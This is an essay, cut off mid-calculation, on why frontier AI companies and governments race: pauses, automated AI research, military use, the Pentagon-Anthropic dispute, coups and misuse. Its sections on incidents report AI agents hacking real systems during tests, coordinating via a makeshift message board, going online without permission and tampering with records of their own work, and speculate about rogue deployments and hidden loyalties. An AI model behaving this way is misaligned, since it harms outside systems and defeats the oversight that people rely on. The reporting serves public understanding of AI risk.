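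In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It suspects that flaws in its ordinary training contributed, but it also blames a contractor's test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. It says that its heavy investment in checking may have prevented worse incidents.

This is some of the best available evidence that haste inside a frontier developer can make its models more dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the haste, because Anthropic doesn't explain why it was producing environments so quickly. Competition is a plausible cause, but a company with no rivals might also have wanted better models as soon as possible.

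Anthropic's motive for skipping one set of outside tests is just as unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes how Anthropic released a powerful model in September 2026 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier models. Skipping the tests might have saved time. But some people saw the decision as a move to align with the Trump administration, and the institute had reported embarrassing behaviour by Anthropic's models the month before. Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision.

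### Delays and unreleased models

Competition doesn't always stop companies from holding back at their own expense. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT launched, because it was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. He believes the delay had "real commercial consequences". This seems likely, since ChatGPT went on to make OpenAI famous, although nobody can know how an earlier Claude would have sold.

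More recent pauses came after something had gone wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, although smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July incidents, and had restarted most of it by the end of August.

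These pauses are counter-evidence, but fear of disaster isn't the only possible explanation for them. Nolan pointed out that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Another hacking incident could have frightened investors and customers, so a short pause may have been good business. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

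The two companies were also slowing down at around the same time, so each had less to lose by pausing. Their pauses therefore don't show that either would have stopped for long while the other moved ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain as damage control. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.) He wrote that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

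Six weeks is a large part of a lead that may last only a few months. But Anthropic expected to start again in January, so the delay doesn't show how long it would wait if its safeguards weren't ready by then.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers a more hopeful view of competition, describing a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company leads others to follow its example. Recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice are encouraged to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's first safety policy offers some support for this view, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

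But Amodei also thinks the strategy works best for a leading company, and admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and that even the best current practices are nowhere near good enough. On this view, a company could improve the industry's standards and still leave the world in more danger.

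### Holding back a model without giving it up

A company can withhold a model from the public and still benefit from using it internally, which researchers call internal deployment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses two unreleased models that Anthropic described in August 2026. One was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's strongest released model, and the company planned to use it only internally. This protects the public from misuse by customers, but the model could still misbehave on the company's own systems. The company can also gain an advantage over rivals if the model helps its researchers.

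Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but a report doesn't by itself stop the company from using the model.

OpenAI also made the competitive argument at the end of November, when it proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company called its own pause costly and argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for dropping its promise. By the end of the year, both companies had shown they could slow down for weeks by themselves, and both were asking for shared rules to go further.

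## Why would people let AI improve itself?

While Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for shared rules, both were handing more of their research to their own models. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research. So far, people have brought this process closer through ordinary decisions about which tasks to give AI.

AI research is an attractive job to automate first. The online essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that a company trying to win the race has little reason to automate anything else yet, except to earn money or attract investors and staff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that the work is mostly digital, that success is often easy to measure, and that AI companies know their own jobs unusually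 well. The paper, whose co-authors include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic, also warns that automating this work could end in loss of control.

### Less review at each step

Companies began by having AI write code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how staff used to copy short snippets from a chatbot, then let agents edit whole files, and now let agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. This saves labour. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

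People can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review became a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service, all of which staff had missed. Anthropic and its customers bear most of the risk from the bugs it misses, because they suffer when the service fails, so the company has a good reason to check.

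The next task is running experiments, where the main gain is speed. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training runs would speed up far less than this.

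A harder test involved the problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the expected worst and best results. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

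Agents that run experiments need access to a lot of computers, and often nobody watches each step. This can put outsiders at risk too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran that test.

People still choose most research directions. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen poorly and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

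A company that let AI choose its research directions could gain a lead over rivals that still waited for people to decide. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice faults in new models. If that led to a loss of control, the whole public would be harmed, even though only one company had gained the advantage.

People could let AI improve itself without ever deciding to give up oversight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. A researcher who checked all of this work would have little time for anything else, and a colleague who checked less would get more done.

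### Why a small lead could be worth more

In an ordinary product race, this year's car does little to help engineers design next year's. If each new model takes 12 months to develop, a company with a three-month lead stays a quarter of a model ahead.

Suppose each new AI model doubles the speed of its developer's research. The first model takes 12 months to build, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. The lead remains three months, but the amount of progress a developer makes in three months can grow or shrink, depending on how much harder each model is to build than the last.

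| Work needed for each new model | Time to build the fourth model | What the three-month lead is worth by then |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last one | 1.5 months | Two models |
| 1.5 times as much | 5.1 months | 59% of a model |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 25% of a model |
| Three times as much | 40.5 months | 7% of a model |
| The same, but six months of waiting for computers never get shorter | 6.75 months | 44% of a model |

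In the first two rows, an early start becomes more valuable with every model, and so does any shortcut that secures it. With twice the work, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and the race is like the one between car makers. With three times the work, the early start loses most of its value. The last row shows the effect of limited computing power. Even if the rest of the work took no time, the six months of waiting would remain, so the lead could never be worth more than half a model.

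The example also assumes that the rival can't use the leader's models. If the leader sells access to its newest model, the rival's research speeds up too. Gan's takeoff model treats a head start more simply, as something that improves a developer's odds of winning the market.

Chan and colleagues use r, the returns to research effort, to describe whether AI research would speed up faster than it gets harder once AI does all of it. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. They call this an intelligence explosion.

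The estimates rest on limited data, and several things could hinder an intelligence explosion. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause one. Chan and colleagues don't know whether they do, because researchers can already learn a lot from very small models. Training runs can also take three months or more. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace past 2028, although models can learn coding and mathematics from their own attempts. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about the risks, the timing and whether such an explosion is possible.

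If a developer thinks there is a fair chance that it is in the first or second row of the table, falling three months behind looks much more dangerous than it would in another industry.

### How far automation has gone

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as needing only high-level human supervision. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of this work.

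The rise is too steep to be noise, but the level is less certain because Claude models judged Claude's contribution. That quarter of the work may also not be the most important part. OpenAI points out that the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks.

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company measures this by tracing lines of production code back to Claude. The tracing misses some of Claude's code, and other software wrote some of the remaining lines, so people probably wrote less than 20 percent. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said Claude's share is 90 percent or more, but their estimate also counts scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's engineers were each merging eight times as much code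 a day in spring 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

Staff opinion is weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with its best model compared with working without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company suspects the true figure was lower. METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's previous risk report for its small sample and its wording, and had noted that people find such effects hard to judge.

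Faster staff don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour would have to become about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic's own estimate implied closer to 40 times. Because these figures differ so much, it makes more sense to measure progress directly than to infer it from how fast staff work.

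METR tried to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, with access to results from unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

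A doubling doesn't prove that the gains are compounding, because a single better tool could double the pace once and then stop helping. But METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

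### Benefits and risks before release

Using a model internally gives its developer a competitive benefit before any customer sees the model, and it can create risk just as early. A safety test just before release comes too late for a model that has already spent months writing its successor's training code. The developer also has a reason to keep the model internal for longer, since rivals can't use it until it's released.

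In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were already working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company said in a September post that it screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions made in August. That is more than 21,000 blocked actions, not counting any dangerous ones the screening missed.

Outsiders may not notice an acceleration until well after it starts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, although the results from internal models rule that out.

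Even a company that publishes a lot can leave readers with the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the speedup might plausibly have passed that point, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

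### What developers intend and what a system might do

Both companies say they want people to remain in charge. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. It admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and says it would slow or stop if it could not make a system safe enough.

The agents may not behave as their developers intend. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. Chan and colleagues report that, without being asked to by OpenAI's staff, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

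METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without anyone's knowledge. A misaligned system used for automated research could also pass its faults on to the models it helps build. Human incentives explain why a company would give agents the access they need to do these things, but whether agents would try depends on how they were trained.

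### The case for going ahead

Some motives for speed are generous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people would die because of a delay.

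Faster AI research would not speed up medicine by the same amount, though. Anthropic notes that no amount of intelligence can reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

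OpenAI's other argument is that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Claude's work on supervising stronger models suggests this is realistic. But companies decide how much of the new capacity goes to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research, and 12 percent of the part used by AI doing its own research. The company calls these figures conservative because it counts work as capability work if it helps safety and capability equally. Automation will help safety catch up only if it speeds up safety work more than other AI research, or if companies give safety a larger share.

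Fear of rivals is another reason to let AI improve itself. In June Anthropic wrote that the incentive to break a pause quietly is "enormous", because whoever carries on could take the lead. It expected that it would slow down or pause too if other leading developers verifiably did so.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

By September, Amodei had decided that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and progress could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars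 in damage.

He had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have had little use for the time. He wrote that studying that era's weak models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

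Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic promised to allow regardless of what its rivals did. He then wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He does not want to halt development.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company may well like a rule that makes it harder for rivals to catch up. But if research gains compound, the leader also loses something by slowing down, because its lead would have become more valuable with each new model.

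A slowdown that covers only some models may achieve little. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent in the following week. The chips were too valuable to leave idle, so the computing power used for other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

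Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and wants it to stop. He sees Anthropic's later promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors as only slowing down a bit. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disputes how much time safety research needs, expecting it to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

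## Why do governments push for speed and military use?

Many officials share Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. Governments also want better weapons and faster economic growth, and some want a firmer hold on power at home. These motives affect every developer in a country, because the government writes the rules and often buys their products.

### Four reasons to hurry

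In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI much faster. His strategy (2026) for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, directs officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It calls for new AI models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, and it creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

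The unclassified part of the strategy compares the risk of slowness with the risk of misalignment without estimating either. Commanders have their own reasons to test a model, since an unreliable one could kill the wrong people or ruin an operation. But Hegseth asked for monthly figures on deployment speed and no comparable figures on safety, so an official who delays a system for more tests will look bad in the reports.

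The desire for economic growth can also push governments to develop AI quickly. Slowing down would mean losing investment and jobs, which voters would notice, to avoid a disaster that might never have happened anyway. Companies have presented these economic concerns as a matter of national security. For example, OpenAI argued that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

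A government may also fear a rival's lead in AI even if it has no plans of its own for the technology. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A government that fears falling behind may accept a risk it would refuse without a rival, and it may treat every sign of progress abroad as a reason to drop another precaution.

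The remaining motive is power at home. A ruler might want AI to watch opponents or to replace soldiers and officials who could disobey. The ruler may accept an unreliable system if a revolt seems more dangerous, and has reason to hide the work from anyone who might object.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to build AGI, set out the argument for it. Its first two premises are that AGI is feasible soon and that some rival is racing to build it or probably will. The other two are that whoever controls AGI alone would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world, and that a country's safety depends on who that is.

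The argument for speed is that a country with large numbers of AGI systems could use them to do most of its work, including research. Its economy and technology would pull ahead of other countries', and military superiority would follow. If an authoritarian state got there first, it could end free elections everywhere and stay in power indefinitely. Countries that lost this race might never get the chance to catch up that they could hope for after an ordinary arms race.

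Holding back might not prevent a catastrophe either. If a cautious country stops and a careless one carries on, the world still faces a dangerous system, built by people who took fewer precautions. Supporters of racing can add that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to work on safety, while a country that is behind has no time to spare.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

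### The case against

Their reply appeals only to national self-interest. They argue that even the country likely to win should not race, because countries that race underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits of winning and neglect the alternatives.

They describe five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A misaligned AGI could take over, or people who control an obedient one could use it to dominate everyone else. A country could start a war to stop a rival from finishing its own AGI. Rapid change could weaken one institution after another until society collapsed, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lost any real control. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is not a reason to dismiss the rest. If each had an independent 3 percent chance, for example,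 the chance of at least one happening would be about 14 percent.

But the decision depends on how much of this risk racing adds. If the risk would be 12 percent without a race, a government that dreaded defeat might accept the additional two percentage points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume, based on earlier work, that haste makes the dangers substantially worse, but the formal models support this assumption only under certain conditions.

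If haste adds a lot of risk, a country does better by holding back as long as its rival does too, as in the RAND model with a large shared harm. But if the rival races, the country still does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They think a country can influence its rival's choice through cooperation and perhaps through carefully designed deterrence.

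The same two philosophers, with Matthew Rendall, apply the argument to relations between the great powers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They warn that a country that starts a race could be overtaken, set off a war, or lose control of AI altogether. It could be overtaken because speeding up may provoke its rival to speed up too, and the rival might win.

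Uncertainty about each other's AI could lead countries to war. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they can't easily count AI or measure what it can do, so two countries might each expect to win. They might also fear that a rival's AI could find their submarines and mobile missile launchers and destroy them in a first strike. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state losing ground might respond by automating its decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

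They also give reasons for doubt. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over data centres that look harmless. Many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Rendall and colleagues worry more about Taiwan, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

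A lead in AI might not bring dominance, but the fear that it will could still cause a war. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to become unbeatable has the same reason to strike as one that is right.

### Would a lead last, and could anyone check a deal?

To dominate its rivals, a country has to turn its lead in AI into usable power before they catch up. Suppose it builds AGI six months before its rival but needs two years to produce weapons that could disarm that rival. The rival then has AGI for the last 18 months of that period. An intelligence explosion could lengthen the lead or shorten the two years. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence.

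Theft could shorten a lead too. If the RAND researchers are right that companies can't yet keep out the most capable state hackers, a country might fund a dangerous race and see its rival running the same model soon afterwards. The risk of theft weakens the case for racing, but restraint is still hard because a country with a short lead has little time to spare for safety.

The case for cooperation depends on verification. Large data centres are easier to find than software, but inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, work on other models took up most of the freed computing power, so an inspector who counted busy chips would have noticed little change. A limit on a country's total computing power might therefore be easier to check than a ban on one kind of training, though better algorithms could still get more out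 of the same chips.

Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements. But each government would have to trust the monitoring AI, which would be hard for countries that don't trust each other's inspectors.

### What Washington and Beijing did in autumn 2026

The United States and China began with steps that need little verification. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. SCSP, an American think tank that studies technological competition, notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Before the talks, Trump wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and said China felt the same. Afterwards he said he still intended to outpace China.

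The November meeting in Shenzhen was similarly mixed. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi asked the two countries to work together on safety and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed that day to establish minimum guardrails, and that the United States had tightened limits on advanced chip exports to China just before they met. The United States was trying to slow China's progress while refusing to let others slow its own, the two priorities Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect of a country that races.

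China's record is harder to interpret. It published a safety framework in 2024 that covered loss of control, and expanded the framework in 2025. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) adds that the government is writing rules to ensure users keep the final say over what AI agents do. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had also started building a safety test for large models.

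Yet when Amodei proposed a worldwide slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The article also notes that Beijing released an updated risk framework at about the same time.

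Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The frameworks are some evidence for this, since a government that cared only about speed would have little reason to write about losing control. But publishing a framework is much easier than giving up computing power. China might accept a limit that treated both countries equally, or it might want safety rules at home and no limit on its pace. Nobody can tell which until someone offers it such a limit. Trump has said that constraining AI would only benefit China.

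### Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Governments want such weapons largely for their speed. If one side's drones can react in a fraction of a second, an enemy that waits for a human decision may lose its drones before the decision is made. Both sides might prefer to keep people in charge, but compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

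In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on these weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that they had not decided whether the rules would be legally binding. For now, limits on them depend mostly on national policy and on what suppliers will agree to.

Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon tested how much a supplier can refuse a government. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

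In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei gave different reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to surveillance. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be essential, but he considered current models too unreliable to power them. This objection could stop applying as models improve. He objected to surveillance because the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

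Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore largely about who should decide how the military uses the technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military can't plan properly if a key supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The argument has some force, because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company.

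On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, a category that Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Hegseth also threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

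Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the court found that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The judge noted that a senior official wrote to Amodei the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

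On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

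The dispute shows that a company can turn down a government even when doing so greatly harms the company, but that one refusal may achieve little when other companies want the contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

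### Fewer people who can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. These people can refuse orders. If AI systems could do their work, a small group or even one person might seize power, including in an established democracy.

Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 officers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all 100 cooperate is 0.95^100, about 0.6 percent. If AI does most of the officers' jobs and the plot needs only five people, the chance that all five cooperate is 0.95^5, about 77 percent. Real plots can survive some refusals, and officers influence each other, but the chance of success still rises as the number of people needed falls.

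Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The leader of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into models that the army or the government later relies on. A few people could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else could match.

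A race could make the last of these easier. Governments that fear spies have good reason to keep their best models secret and limit access to a few people, which leaves fewer people to notice misuse. This weakens the case for racing, which usually treats "the United States" or "China" as the winner. Particular people would control the winning system, and a democracy's victory would protect its citizens only if those people gave up the chance to rule them.

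Among other safeguards, Davidson and colleagues propose building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. This could conflict with the clause the Pentagon wants from its suppliers, which permits any lawful use. A coup isn't lawful, but somebody has to judge whether an order is. A human officer can make that judgement and disobey. If an AI system that can't refuse replaces the officer, only the person giving the order is left to judge whether it is lawful.

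## Who would use AI to cause harm on purpose?

A coup needs people who already have some power. Private attackers have much less, but there are many more of them. How AI adds to the danger depends on their goals, because a thief and a would-be mass murderer face different obstacles.

### Four motives

Someone who steals for money weighs the likely takings against the cost of trying and the risk of prison. AI mainly lowers the cost, by replacing labour. Suppose a scam earns $2,000 from one target in every thousand, or an average of $2 per attempt. That is too little to justify spending an hour on each target, but if software can make each attempt for 10 cents, trying everyone is profitable. Thieves usually do not want to kill their victims, although some accept the danger to patients when they shut down a hospital's computers for ransom.

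People with an extreme ideology may want mass death, but they mostly lack the skill to cause it. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer people than the group hoped. AI could give some of that expertise to a group without scientists or money. The group could also be smaller, which makes it harder to catch, because each extra member might go to the police.

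People with a grievance usually have a narrower target. In 2000 an Australian contractor who had failed to get a job with a local council took over the controls of its sewage system and spilled sewage into parks and rivers. He knew the controls because he had worked for the firm that installed them. AI might give an angry outsider some of an insider's knowledge. It could also do so quickly, which would leave the person less time to calm down than if they had to spend months learning.

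Others want to be famous. Herostratus is said to have burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus so that people would remember his name. Fear of being identified, which deters a thief, does little to deter someone who wants to be known for the crime. AI again matters mostly because it can supply skills that such a person lacks.

AI can make an attacker easier or harder to catch. A company that runs a model can watch for abuse and report the user. That protection disappears with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computer. An attacker who uses AI instead of a human accomplice also avoids the risk that the accomplice will later testify in exchange for a shorter sentence.

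In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale.

### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how much more dangerous the same people could become. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose a billion people use AI, and one in ten million of them would carry out a mass-casualty attack if they could. That makes 100 people. If each has a 0.01 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the expected number of attacks is

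100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century.

If AI raises each person's chance to 1 percent, the expected number becomes

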